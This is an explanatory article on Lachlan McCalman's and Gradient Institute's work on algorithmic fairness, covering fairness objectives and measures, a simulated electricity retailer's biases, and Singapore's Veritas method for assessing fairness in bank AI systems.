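# Lachlan McCalman: practical AI fairness, and Gradient Institute's work on the risks of AI agents

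## From machine learning engineering to writing ethics into algorithms, up to 2018

Lachlan McCalman is an Australian machine learning engineer who works on how organisations that hand decisions to software can make that software treat people fairly. He co-founded Gradient Institute, an independent non-profit in Sydney, where he was Chief Practitioner and later chief technology officer. Gradient Institute's *Our Team* page now lists him as "former CTO". Companies and governments use machine learning to decide who gets a loan or whom to audit. Many of them have a written commitment to fairness but no obvious way to turn it into something an engineer can build or an assessor can check. McCalman has tried to close that gap. The NSW Ombudsman thanks him by name in *The new machinery of government* (2021), a special report on the use of machine technology in administrative decisions.

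McCalman's views grew out of his engineering work. He took honours in theoretical physics at the Australian National University and a doctorate in machine learning at the University of Sydney, according to The Conversation's *Lachlan McCalman* profile, and then worked at National ICT Australia (NICTA), partly on where to drill for geothermal energy. Drilling kilometres down is expensive, and surface measurements such as gravity are consistent with many arrangements of rock. McCalman, O'Callaghan and colleagues therefore computed probabilities over many possible structures in *Distributed Bayesian Geophysical Inversions* (2014), because a single best guess leaves out alternatives that could change the decision to drill. Their method also represented expert opinion as an explicit starting distribution, so anyone could see how much of the result came from human judgement. McCalman went on to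 lead the Inference Systems Engineering group at Data61, the data science arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. The group's projects for government and industry included targeted auditing, which uses predictions to choose whom to audit. *Lachlan McCalman*, a biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), traces the team's concern with the ethics of large-scale AI to this work.

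### Objectives and fairness measures

The software is a predictive model, a formula that uses adjustable numbers called parameters to turn facts about a person into a prediction. Engineers collect past cases with known outcomes and choose an objective, the mathematical quantity that training will maximize or minimize. A computer then adjusts the parameters step by step to improve that quantity, so engineers do not write the prediction rules by hand.

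Suppose a university holds records of N past students. Write xᵢ for what it knew about student i at entry, yᵢ for the mark the student went on to get, and f(xᵢ) for the model's prediction. A common objective is to minimise the average squared error:

(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Only this expression and the data influence the search for parameters. If the model errs mostly on one kind of student, the sum includes the size of those errors but not which students they were about.

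A fairness measure is a number computed from a system's data, predictions or decisions that compares how the system treats different groups. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which anti-discrimination law forbids certain unequal treatment. McCalman (2021), in *Assessing AI fairness in finance*, gave the example of comparing a system's error rates for men and women. An engineer can compute such a number afterwards, as a check, or write it into the objective. One standard way of writing it in is to minimise

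average error + λ × (gap in error between the groups)

where λ is a number that somebody picks. At λ = 0 the gap counts for nothing. A larger λ means accepting more error overall in return for a smaller gap. No theorem supplies the right value, and much of what McCalman argued in 2018 comes down to who should supply it and how.

### The university admissions example

McCalman (2018) made the case to general readers in *Ethics by numbers*, an August essay for the news site The Conversation. A learning algorithm generalises from examples and does not understand the context in which it operates, so he claimed that its ethics must be given to it as an explicit mathematical formula. The World Economic Forum republished the essay as *How can we build machines that feel empathy?*, although it likens these algorithms to pocket calculators. His running example is a university that stops selecting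 on previous marks and instead enrols the applicants a model predicts will do well. The model is trained on earlier applicants and their results to be accurate on average.

A model's average accuracy can hide poor predictions for a small group. The records of a male-dominated course include few women, so predicting their results badly barely lowers the model's overall accuracy. McCalman wrote that it might be 90% accurate overall and only 50% accurate for women. He gave no head counts, but suppose there are 1,000 applicants, 100 of them women, and the model makes a yes-or-no prediction of whether each will succeed. If it is right about 850 of the 900 men and 50 of the 100 women, it is 90% accurate overall and 94.4% accurate for men, but no better than a coin toss for women.

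McCalman's remedy is an objective that cares equally about accuracy for men and for women. The plain average of the two group figures, (94.4 + 50) / 2, is 72.2%, and a model that looked good now looks mediocre. More to the point, the change can alter which model wins. Compare it with a second, invented model that does much better on women and somewhat worse on men:

| | Men right, of 900 | Women right, of 100 | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with groups weighted equally |
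|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 850 (94.4%) | 50 (50%) | 90% | 72.2% |
| Model B | 800 (88.9%) | 80 (80%) | 88% | 84.4% |

Training for overall accuracy gives the university model A, while weighting the groups equally gives it model B, which makes 30 more correct predictions about women and 50 fewer about men. Equal weighting would favour model B even if it made far more mistakes about men, because each woman in this example counts nine times as much as each man. That may be the right policy, but it is a substantive ethical position, and "care equally" makes it sound like a technical detail. Equal weighting also doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. Under it, a model that is right about every man and 70 of the 100 women scores 85%, ahead of one that is right about 84% of each group. A university that wants to close the gap in accuracy needs to penalise the gap directly, as the λ term above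 does.

McCalman's next worry was uncertainty, and here the geothermal work shows. Some models can estimate how confident each prediction deserves to be, and he suggested that a university might want to give uncertain applicants the benefit of the doubt. Say the entry mark is 70 and the model predicts 68 for two applicants, with a margin of one mark for the first and ten for the second. A benefit-of-the-doubt rule admits the second and turns away the first. The rule is only as good as the margins, so the objective has to include them. A common choice is to minimise, for a prediction μ with stated spread σ,

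log σ + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

averaged over the training data. A small σ lowers the first term but magnifies any error in the second, so false confidence costs the model and so does needless vagueness. Applicants from small groups will often have the wider margins, because the model has seen fewer people like them. The benefit of the doubt then works in their favour, and a cautious rule that admitted only near-certain successes would shut them out.

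Neither change helps if the marks are wrong. If professors marked a minority unfairly in the past, the records will show that minority performing worse, and a model that predicts those records perfectly will repeat the unfairness. McCalman proposed changing the objective to compensate. If the bias were five marks, the engineers could add five marks to the affected results before computing any error. But the size of the bias cannot be worked out from the records alone, and Gradient Institute's white paper *Practical Challenges for Ethical AI* (2019) warns that discrimination hidden in past decisions can be impossible to detect without other data. To estimate the bias, the university would need a research project, such as a blind re-marking of old exam scripts.

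In McCalman's view, the hardest problem is that ethical aims conflict. He wrote that raising accuracy for one minority group will reduce it for another. This is not always true, because better data can improve predictions for everyone, but it holds once a model is about as good as its data allow. According to the Gradient Institute paper, many definitions of fairness are also impossible to satisfy together. The objective must still combine the competing aims, and McCalman acknowledged that how to balance them is a matter of judgement with no single answer.

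### Who chooses the numbers

McCalman discussed that judgement in Data61's *D61+ Live* interview, recorded before a showcase event held, according to Inspiring NSW (2018), in Brisbane on 18 and 19 September. He insisted that three questions are ethical, not technical: which notion of fairness fits a given system, whose disadvantage it should consider, and how much profit or efficiency to give up for fairness. Choosing λ in the notation above is therefore an ethical decision. Building a system that achieves the chosen balance, by finding good parameters for a given λ, is a hard technical problem.

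The split is useful because it keeps programmers from setting policy by default and managers from dismissing policy as a technical detail. In practice, the work has to alternate between policy and engineering. Nobody can sensibly decide how much accuracy for men to exchange for accuracy for women before seeing which trade-offs are possible with the data, and only the engineers can work those out.

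Even with the list in front of them, people struggle to put numbers on trade-offs. "Humans don't really think like that," McCalman said, and he described getting those numbers out of people as a big challenge in its own right. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers a reason: most human values are implicit, so people rely on them without being aware of it. It accepts that software can calculate a supposedly best choice when there are few options and the criteria are things like cost or weight. Admissions is not much like that. An admissions officer may be quite sure that model B is better but not know whether misjudging one woman's application should count as much as misjudging nine men's or two. This suggests showing people concrete outcomes, asking which they would defend, and working out the weight from their answers.

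McCalman proposed a new job, the "ethics engineer". This person would draw out a system's ethical requirements from its designers, convert them into a mathematical objective, and monitor how well the algorithm meets that objective in use. In 2018 data scientists did this work, if anyone did, and he thought it got too little attention. He offered the role only as a first step. One weakness is that the requirements come from the designers, with no input from the applicants. In the interview he pointed out that companies and governments answer to profits, savings and performance targets, which makes it hard to ask them for costly trade-offs. An ethics engineer employed by them would meet the same resistance.

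### Does the ethics have to be a formula?

The claim that a system's ethics must be an explicit formula is hard to fault on a modest reading. A trained model has an objective whether or not anyone thought about ethics, and leaving a consideration out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. The Gradient Institute paper imagines a lending system that could maximise profit by refusing every applicant from some racial minority, and would do so if profit were its only objective.

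A problem arises when what matters cannot be measured. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish a construct, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, from its observable stand-in. COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but an arrest is not the same as a crime. McCalman's university has this problem even before fairness is considered, because it treats "will perform well" as "will get high marks". *Culture in the Code* (2026) adds that defining the stand-in precisely does not solve the problem, because the stand-in then becomes the target and leaves less room for the original value.

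*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that for sufficiently complex objectives nobody can measure, even in principle, how far a system has drifted from what people wanted. That seems too pessimistic for the kind of decisions McCalman had in mind. The Gradient Institute paper describes an American case in which an algorithm used the expected cost of treatment as a proxy for health risk. Researchers discovered the flaw by comparing the proxy with patients' actual health. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same expected cost, probably because poorer access to care had kept their costs down. For some harms there is no better measure to compare a proxy with, and McCalman later conceded that mathematics cannot really capture mental anguish.

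Another objection would hold even if measurement were perfect. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that no equation can settle what is fair, because fairness can be procedural, contextual and politically contestable. They call overlooking this the Formalism Trap. In their clearest example, firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be lawful. A fairness measure that compares outcomes cannot tell the two apart, because the outcome is the same. They also describe courts where a risk tool carries a guarantee about racial disparity but judges follow its advice only some of the time, so the guarantee no longer covers the decisions defendants receive. These examples are strong evidence against the idea that a model can contain all the ethics of a decision. A right of appeal or a duty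 to give reasons, for instance, belongs to the institution that uses the model.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the strongest objection to the weights. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality share no common measure, and concludes that no correct weighting exists. Even if that is so, the university still has to admit somebody, and any model it uses will trade errors that affect some people for errors that affect others. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the choice as one between explicit value judgements that people can contest and implicit ones under private control. Where there is no single right answer, it suggests trying a range of plausible weights to see which decisions stay the same. Applicants who get in under all of them raise no dispute, so a committee should spend its time on the others.

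This reply is the best defence of McCalman's position, but it works only if someone outside the organisation can read the weights. Jacobs and Wallach warn that disputes about values become less accessible to the people the system is most likely to affect when they are expressed in mathematics. A λ in a configuration file is explicit only in a technical sense. So the formula is necessary for anything the trained model itself is to take into account, but that is a much weaker claim than McCalman's, which is that building ethics in this way is the "only way" for governments and companies to keep to society's standards.

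McCalman was also writing about models that output a score or a probability, whereas today's large language models produce text and can take instructions in ordinary words. Constitutional AI, a method for training such models, uses principles written in natural language where McCalman expected numerical weights. Training still optimises a mathematical quantity, but the designer no longer has to express every ethical requirement as an equation, so the comparison with a pocket calculator no longer fits these systems well. His point about trade-offs still applies. An instruction to be both accurate and fair to women does not specify how many mistakes about men are as bad as one mistake about a woman, but the model's behaviour will imply some ratio, even if nobody chose it.

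## Gradient Institute's founding and the Human Rights Commission's bias simulation, 2019 to 2020

In December 2018, four months after McCalman's essay on putting ethics into formulas, Insurance Australia Group (IAG), the University of Sydney and Data61 announced that they would found an institute for ethical AI, with IAG as lead partner. CSIRO's *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware Artificial Intelligence* (2018) named Bill Simpson-Young, a director at Data61, as chief executive and Tiberio Caetano as chief scientist. Simpson-Young said the institute was needed because AI learns from data that reflect the past, so a recruitment system trained on old hiring records can work against groups that were rare in an occupation. The founders wanted to develop open-source tools to counter this. McCalman, another co-founder, moved from Data61 to become Chief Practitioner.

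### Funding and independence

IAG, the university and Data61 jointly funded the institute in its early years, according to *Gradient Institute*, a page by the philosophy research group MINT Research. CivicGraph's *GRADIENT INSTITUTE LTD*, compiled from Australia's charity register, lists revenue of A$2.5 million in 2020 and A$2.0 million in 2023, when the institute had the equivalent of about seven full-time staff. Only about A$230,000 of the 2023 revenue came from government and A$15,000 from donations.

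The institute's government work has grown since then. Stoago's *What does GRADIENT INSTITUTE LTD do for the Australian Government?*, a compilation of federal contract notices, shows contracts worth A$11,000 in 2020 and A$710,000 in 2025. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources accounts for more than half the total value. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, has also paid for some of the institute's educational work.

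The institute nevertheless calls itself independent. Its *2025 Impact Report* points out that it has no shareholders and sells no AI products, so nobody there profits from promoting a technology. Its *Safe and Responsible AI for Public Benefit* goes further, claiming that the institute answers to its mission and not to commercial or political interests. That claim is harder to accept without qualification. IAG hoped from the start to be an early user of the institute's tools, and it had bought Caetano's previous company, Ambiata, in 2014. Julie Batch, who spoke for IAG at the launch, is now a non-executive member of the institute's board. The institute also lobbied the industry department, its largest government client, to set up an AI safety institute, and by its own count it wrote or influenced 80% of the department's AI guides for industry between 2019 and 2025.

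This means some findings would cost the institute money, for instance that an insurer's prices are unfair or that the department's guidance doesn't work, but it isn't evidence that a client ever changed a finding. A charity with paying clients can best show its independence by publishing work that outsiders can check, as the institute did with its best-known early project.

### The simulated electricity retailer

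The Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent statutory body, published the project as a technical paper in November 2020. *Using artificial intelligence to make decisions* (Lattimore, O'Callaghan et al., 2020) simulates an electricity retailer that predicts which customers will be profitable. Its authors are Finn Lattimore, Simon O'Callaghan, Zoe Paleologos, Alistair Reid, Edward Santow (then Human Rights Commissioner), Holli Sargeant and Andrew Thomsen. McCalman is not listed as an author or thanked in the paper. Gradient Institute led the technical work and released the code. The Consumer Policy Research Centre, a think tank, helped fund the project, and the other partners were the consumer group CHOICE and Data61.

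Australian electricity retailers can generally turn a customer down, and some run credit checks. The imaginary company wants customers who pay reliably and need little support, so it offers its competitive contracts only to applicants it expects to be profitable. Other applicants may have to accept a worse deal on an essential service.

The team invented the customers for two reasons. It avoided using anyone's personal data, and it could introduce one bias at a time, whereas real records may contain several at once. For each scenario the team specified what causes what, for example that income affects profitability, and added random variation for things the company cannot see, such as whether a person tends to pay on time. It normally trained the model on 10,000 records, each with some facts about a customer and a label, profitable or not. The model was a logistic regression, which turns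 a weighted sum of the facts x into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The company makes an offer when p is above a threshold.

### Three fairness measures

Take a group of n applicants, of whom s are suitable, meaning that they would be profitable. The company selects d applicants from the group, and c of those are suitable. The paper defines its three fairness measures in words, which amount to the following comparisons between groups 1 and 2:

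- **Selection parity:** d₁/n₁ = d₂/n₂. The same share of each group gets an offer.
- **Equal opportunity:** c₁/s₁ = c₂/s₂. A suitable applicant has the same chance of an offer in either group.
- **Precision parity:** c₁/d₁ = c₂/d₂. An applicant with an offer is equally likely to be suitable in either group.

The fractions are tied together, because within any group

(d/n) × (c/d) = (s/n) × (c/s)

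Both sides equal c/n. The fraction s/n is the group's base rate, the share of its members who are suitable. Two groups with different base rates cannot match on all three measures unless the company selects no suitable applicants.

Suppose 60 of 100 people in one group are suitable and 40 of 100 in another. A model that makes no errors gives both groups perfect opportunity and precision, but it selects 60 people from the first group and 40 from the second. To select 60 from each, the company must add 20 unsuitable people from the second group, which lowers that group's precision from 100% to 67%.

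### The five scenarios

The table shows Lattimore and colleagues' results before and after a remedy. Each gap compares the named group with everyone else, and a minus sign means the group's rate was lower.

| Scenario and group | Remedy | Selection gap, % | Opportunity gap, % | Precision gap, % | Accuracy for the group, % | Accuracy for others, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different base rates: Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples | Lower threshold for the group | −25 → −2 | −4 → +5 | −8 → −23 | 87 → 79 | 91 → 91 |
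| Historical bias: women | Retrain on current data | −16 → −1 | −13 → 0 | +5 → +1 | 88 → 93 | 93 → 93 |
| Label bias: south-east Asian Australians | Remove the bias from the labels | −10 → −1 | −1 → 0 | −1 → +1 | 93 → 94 | 94 → 94 |
| Under-representation: under-25s | Add 900 records of young people | +23 before | −9 before | +2 before | 87 → 90 | 94 → 95 |
| Inflexible model: under-25s | Let the model use age | −18 → +5 | −9 → +6 | +18 → +7 | 91 → 94 | 85 → 86 |

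In the base-rate scenario, the data and model are sound, but the simulated model reproduces the effects of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples' lower average incomes. Lowering the group's threshold nearly closed the selection gap but almost tripled the precision gap, and accuracy for the group fell by eight percentage points. Because a lower threshold can only turn refusals into offers, this fall means that for every 100 Indigenous applicants, new offers to unprofitable customers outnumbered those to profitable ones by about eight. The authors expect that the company would have to cancel the unprofitable customers' debts and absorb the loss. They also assume that an offer benefits whoever receives it. If the company tried to collect the debts instead, lowering the threshold could hurt some of the people it was meant to help.

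Historical bias was easier to correct. The company trained its model on old records, from a time when women appeared less profitable than they are now. The team tried deleting the sex column, as many businesses would, but this only reduced the selection gap from 16% to 10% and the opportunity gap from 13% to 8%, because the retrained model put a large negative weight on browsing history instead. It marked down anyone, including some men, who visited websites popular with women. Retraining on current data removed nearly all of the gap and made the model more accurate about women, though a real company may not have enough recent data to do this.

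Label bias is the most worrying of the five because two of the three measures barely detect it. The team imagined call-centre staff who grant fewer payment extensions to south-east Asian Australians. Those customers then accumulate late payments, which make them look unprofitable in the records. Opportunity and precision are both calculated using those records to determine who was suitable, so each showed a gap of only 1%. McCalman's example of professors who marked a minority unfairly has the same structure, and in both cases the remedy needs evidence from outside the records. The team suggested comparing how staff respond to different customers. They also gave an example from policing, where drug residues in a community's sewage can reveal whether its arrest rate for possession exaggerates its drug use.

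In the under-representation scenario, people under 25 made up less than 1% of the training data. The model selected them at a higher rate than older people, yet missed a larger share of the suitable ones. By the identity above, a larger share of the young applicants must have been suitable, so a company that checked only selection rates would have thought it was favouring them. Extra records helped. The paper also considers weighting the groups equally in training, which was McCalman's remedy in 2018, but warns that this magnifies the influence of unusual individuals. With fewer than 100 young people among 10,000 records, each would count about a hundred times as much as an older person.

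In the last scenario, the team gave the model plenty of data on young people but withheld age and everything correlated with it. Income predicted profitability well for older applicants and less well for younger ones, but the model had to apply one rule to both. It was more accurate for younger applicants (91%) than for older ones (85%), even though the younger group was the disadvantaged one. Its mistakes with older applicants were disproportionately offers to unprofitable customers, while it refused too many suitable young applicants. An objective that only balanced accuracy between the groups would have pushed the model to do better for the over-25s. Restoring age raised accuracy for both groups and brought the measures closer to parity, which shows that hiding a protected attribute can cause the unfairness it is meant to prevent.

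Only the base-rate remedy made predictions worse. In the other four scenarios, neither group lost accuracy, because the data or the model had a defect to repair.

### Putting a price on unfairness

A separate threshold corrects a model after training. McCalman wanted the ethics in the objective itself, and he is the fifth of six authors of a paper that puts it there. Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, dealt with models that predict an amount, such as an insurance premium, where there are no simple selection rates to compare. They measured unfairness by how much the predictions reveal about people's groups. A second, simple model tries to guess each person's group from the predicted amount, and training minimises

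prediction error + λ × (size of the parameters) + γ × (success at guessing the group)

The λ term is a routine guard against fitting noise, and γ sets how heavily unfairness is penalised. If a change to the parameters would add 0.02 to the error and take 0.01 off the guessing term, training makes the change only when γ is above 2. This version generalises selection parity. To generalise equal opportunity, the method also gives the second model the true outcome, so the penalty applies only to differences between people whose outcomes were the same. In tests on American crime and law-school data, the method balanced accuracy and fairness about as well as an established one, and its running time grew in proportion to the number of records rather than its square.

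### What a simulation can show

The team built each bias into the simulation, so it knew the cause of every gap and could see whether a remedy worked. This makes the paper good evidence about mechanisms. One example is enough to prove that deleting a protected attribute can make matters worse. The results were the same with 20,000 and 50,000 records, so they are not accidents of a small sample.

The sizes of the gaps depend on assumptions about how many customers are profitable and how well the data predict profitability, which the authors concede would be difficult to measure in reality. The 25% figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how often real retailers turn away Indigenous customers. The authors do not accuse any company of the conduct they simulate.

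A real company also has to work out which scenario it is in, and the table suggests this is harder than Simpson-Young implied when the paper came out. Algorithmic biases "can be identified and steps taken to address problems", Simpson-Young said, as CSIRO (2020) reported. Different base rates and label bias both produced a large selection gap and a small opportunity gap, but they need different responses. If base rates differ, the company has to decide how much to compensate for social inequality, whereas label bias requires it to correct false records. Real companies usually know even less than the simulated one, because they find out whether a customer is profitable only after taking that customer on. They can therefore calculate precision but not opportunity, which depends on how many suitable people they turned away.

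### Unfair and unlawful

Lattimore and colleagues define algorithmic bias as "erroneous or unjustified differential treatment" between two groups, which is deliberately broader than unlawful discrimination. Australian law forbids treating people less favourably because of a protected attribute (direct discrimination). It also forbids unreasonable rules that apply to everyone but disadvantage people who share such an attribute (indirect discrimination). A gap in a fairness measure is a warning that either kind of discrimination may have occurred. Deciding whether a company has broken a law such as the Racial Discrimination Act requires a detailed legal analysis, which the paper does not include for any of its scenarios.

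The law does not always match the fairness measures. Insurers may lawfully treat people differently on actuarial grounds in some circumstances, and a "special measure" to redress disadvantage may justify treating a group more favourably. A lower threshold for a disadvantaged group might qualify as a special measure. Australian law also does not expressly prohibit discrimination by socio-economic status, so a model can exclude poor people without breaching these acts. Even a person with a good claim has to understand the basis of the decision and prove each legal element, which is difficult for someone who may not know that software was involved.

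The authors argue that very few companies want to be as unfair as they can get away with, and that reputation and ethics will lead them to act before a court does. In the historical-bias scenario, a company also has a financial reason to act, because the outdated model turns away women who would have been profitable. In the base-rate scenario, however, the unfair model is the more profitable one, so a company that corrects it gives up some profit.

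## Assessing fairness at banks: the Singapore method, 2020 to 2022

A company that has to give up profit to be fair will want to know how fair anyone expects it to be. Banks in Singapore have had an official answer since November 2018, when the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for AI in finance (the FEAT principles). The four on fairness amount to this:

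- F1: AI-driven decisions do not systematically disadvantage any person or group, unless the firm can justify them.
- F2: The firm can justify each personal attribute it uses as an input.
- F3: The firm regularly checks its data and models for accuracy, relevance and unintentional bias.
- F4: The firm regularly reviews the decisions, so that models behave as it intended.

These principles are hard to object to, but also hard to build anything from. F1 lets a bank systematically disadvantage a group if it has a justification, but doesn't define systematic disadvantage or a good enough reason. Fairness measures don't resolve this either, since even the three in the electricity simulation can conflict. MAS recognised the gap and, according to Gradient Institute's *Designing a practical approach to AI fairness*, began by asking, if society demands that a bank's use of AI be fair, "what is the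 bank to actually do?"

### Who built the method

To answer it, MAS convened Veritas, a consortium of banks, insurers and technology firms that it announced in November 2019. In the first phase, according to Finextra's *Monetary Authority of Singapore begins collation of 'fairness' metrics for bank AI*, the Singaporean bank UOB and the AI firm Element AI worked on credit scoring, while HSBC, Gradient Institute and IAG's Firemark Labs worked on customer marketing. The consortium had 25 members by then. It published the method and case studies on 6 January 2021.

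A group developed the method, and McCalman's part in it is clearest from his explanations of the design. He wrote *Assessing AI fairness in finance* that February. In March he, his colleague Daniel Steinberg and people from Element AI taught the method at FAccT, the main academic conference on algorithmic fairness. In January 2022 the magazine *Computer* published a four-page article with McCalman as first author, written with Steinberg, Grace Abuhamad, Marc-Etienne Brunet, Robert Williamson and Richard Zemel.

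### Eighteen questions and an assessor

An assessment consists of 18 questions in five parts. Li, in *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*, a set of slides by an MAS official, lists them:

| Part | Task |
|---|---|
| A | Describe the system's objectives and context |
| B | Examine the data and models for unintended bias |
| C | Measure disadvantage |
| D | Justify the use of personal attributes |
| E | Examine how the bank monitors and reviews the system |

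The system owners, the people at the bank responsible for the system's design and operation, carry out most of the assessment. They set its scope, adapt it to the system and gather the information. They then choose their fairness measures and record their reasons, complete the analysis, and respond to feedback from inside the bank. The last step in Li's sequence is to report externally.

An independent assessor reads the owners' answers and evidence and judges how closely the system follows the fairness principles. That judgement is a matter of degree and takes expertise, so a bank can't reach it by counting ticks on a checklist. Designers of new systems can work through the same questions before building anything, which costs much less than finding a problem once the system is turning customers away.

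### Owners have to say what they mean by fair

McCalman and his colleagues were writing one method for a whole industry, and they decided that it could not prescribe a fairness measure. McCalman gave the example of hiring. One employer sets quotas for women to undo past discrimination, and another hides applicants' gender from the people who choose. Both employers call their policy fair, and each policy has thoughtful defenders, but they will lead to different people being hired. Picking a fairness measure for an AI system is the same sort of choice. No jurisdiction had made that choice for banks by law, so McCalman concluded that the system owners had to make it.

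Each owner must therefore "stake a claim" about what the system should achieve and how to measure it, preferably at the design stage, because an owner who writes the aim after seeing the results can simply describe what the system already does. In an invented example, an owner might write, "Among applicants who would repay, the share we approve should differ by no more than two percentage points between men and women." Somebody can then check whether the system meets that aim.

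The "ethics engineer" of 2018 has dropped out, and the people responsible for the system answer for the choice themselves.

### Working back from harms

System owners still need help finding a fairness measure, but if they were given a catalogue, they would be tempted to pick one by its name. In McCalman's method, they first write down whom the system affects and what each person stands to gain or lose. Next they estimate how those harms and benefits fall across the population, and only then derive a measure, which may be standard or new.

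Working this way reveals that most standard measures treat all harms as the same size. McCalman's example is a cancelled credit card, which is a nuisance to a wealthy customer but a disaster for someone who is briefly short of money. A bank that cancels the same share of cards in both groups therefore still harms one group much more than the other.

The marketing team applied the approach to a synthetic system that chooses whom to contact about a personal loan. The team held that if marketing causes someone to take a product they would not otherwise have taken, it bears some responsibility for the product's effects on that person. They rejected the argument that such a system only sends messages and that the credit department answers for bad loans. McCalman compared it to a system that encourages people to smoke, which nobody would assess without considering the effects of smoking.

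Some customers would have walked in and asked for the loan anyway, and marketing did not cause their defaults. The team therefore looked at how far marketing raised the default rate compared with these "walk-in" customers, overall and for groups at particular risk. For a group g, one way to write the harm is

h(g) = P(takes the loan and defaults | contacted, g) − P(takes the loan and defaults | not contacted, g)

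The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the Veritas case studies. Take 1,000 financially secure customers and 1,000 at-risk customers, and compare what happens with and without marketing:

| | Loans without marketing | Loans with marketing | Defaults without marketing | Defaults with marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure customers | 40 | 100 | 2 | 8 |
| At-risk customers | 40 | 100 | 4 | 22 |

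The bank contacts everyone, so it has selection parity. Marketing adds 60 loans in each group, so a model that optimises sales would give the two groups equal priority. But marketing also causes 6 extra defaults among secure customers and 18 among at-risk ones, so h is 0.6 percentage points for the first group and 1.8 for the second. If being contacted doesn't change how walk-in customers behave, 30% of the loans that marketing adds in the at-risk group end in default, compared with 10% of that group's walk-in loans.

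Marketing also adds loans that people repay, 54 in the secure group and 42 in the at-risk group. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many repaid loans it takes to offset one default. If it takes five, the secure group gains overall (54 − 5 × 6 = 24) and the at-risk group loses (42 − 5 × 18 = −48). If it takes two, both groups gain. McCalman called such trade-offs an unsolved problem, and the method does not solve it. But a bank using the method has to consider how much weight to give a default, which it would not have to do if it only compared contact rates.

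A real bank cannot observe the same customer both with and without marketing. To estimate h, it would need to leave a random sample of customers uncontacted and wait to see which loans go bad, which can take years.

### Nationality in the marketing case

Jamieson and Lai (2021), in *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics*, describe another part of HSBC's simulated study. Foreign nationals had historically been approved for loans less often, so a marketing system that learned from those records could disadvantage them further. One option considered was to adjust the threshold for foreign nationals to counter this. The study also found that removing nationality from the model would raise the rejection rate among foreign applicants. This is probably because the bank would invite applications from more people it would then refuse. Part D covers such cases, and the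 bank could justify using nationality because this served the aims it had stated in part A.

Still, the two remedies conflict. Marketing to more foreign nationals gives them more access to loans but also exposes more of them to refusal, unless the bank changes how it approves loans. The owner of a marketing system may be unable to make that change.

For monitoring, HSBC suggested an analysis before each campaign, checks on the system's output while it runs, and a review by senior managers afterwards.

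### Effort in proportion to risk

A large bank may have hundreds of AI systems, many of them small experiments, and a full assessment of each would be impossible. McCalman's advice on risk management is to sort them first. A model that only informs future research might be exempt. He suggested grouping the others by

- internal complexity, which makes behaviour harder to reason about;
- degree of autonomy;
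- the size of the impact when the system makes a mistake;
- the number of people affected.

The systems ranked highest get all the questions, and those lower down get a subset or a less detailed analysis. Banks already rank their models, but mainly by how much money the bank could lose. McCalman recommended adding customer fairness to those reviews so that banks would not need a separate bureaucracy. He left the details to each bank because their internal processes differ so much.

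One weakness of the sorting is that a bank has to estimate the impact of a system's mistakes before doing the analysis that would reveal them. A model that looks harmless on average may be very bad for a few hundred people, yet it would rank low because so few are affected. A sensible precaution would be to run a quick harms analysis on every system that affects customers and to audit a few low-ranked systems at random.

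### Can a bank set itself an easy test?

Suppose the bank in the illustration says it aims to contact both groups at the same rate. It would meet that aim perfectly while causing three times as many defaults among at-risk customers. Letting owners choose the fairness aim seems to let them pick whichever one makes them look good.

McCalman's reply separates the question of what is fair in a given situation from the question of whether the system does what its owners say it should. An expert can answer the second from the evidence, but the first is an ethical question on which the assessor has no special authority. He therefore wanted banks to share parts of their assessments with affected customers, ethics panels, regulators or the public, who could then criticise the owners' aims. The method also makes evasion harder than it looks, because an owner who has listed default as a harm but has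 no measure for it must explain why, and the assessor can reject a poor justification under F1.

That is a good reply if outsiders get to see the aim, which McCalman hoped for but could not ensure. His article explains that they might not, because an assessment contains a system's priorities, performance and customer profiles, which competitors would want and privacy law may protect. The team used synthetic and open data in its published case studies for this reason. But a bank could publish its aim, its measure and the result without revealing much about its customers or models, and MAS could read the rest in confidence. If banks disclose less than that, the first question is left to the people who benefit most from an easy answer.

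### Do fairness measures say anything about people's lives?

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes the more basic complaint that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous" relationship with what happens to people. He thinks fairness is a property of the whole institution that makes a decision. He points to hiring-software vendors that advertise passing bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let independent auditors test whether their products predict job performance. A tool could treat men and women identically and still be worthless if it scores both on irrelevant details. One video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

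Starting from harms answers much of this. A default caused by marketing harms a person, and h measures it directly. Narayanan himself wants researchers to ask what an intervention changes for someone, not only to predict outcomes. He gives the example of two students who are both likely to drop out, one because of academic trouble and the other to found a company. Only the first has much use for tutoring. The walk-in comparison applies the same thinking to loans. F3 also requires banks to check accuracy, so an assessor has reason to ask whether a system works at all.

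The Singapore method does less to address Narayanan's point about institutions. An assessment covers one system, but the foreign nationals in HSBC's case were subject to a marketing model and then a lending decision. Narayanan also stresses the right to appeal, citing the Dutch welfare-fraud scandal that brought down a government in 2021. In Singapore, appeals come under FEAT's accountability principles, which the consortium left for its next phase. Narayanan also wants goals to reflect a considered compromise between stakeholders. Under the Singapore method, the system's owners decide the goals, and borrowers can object only if the bank shows them the decision.

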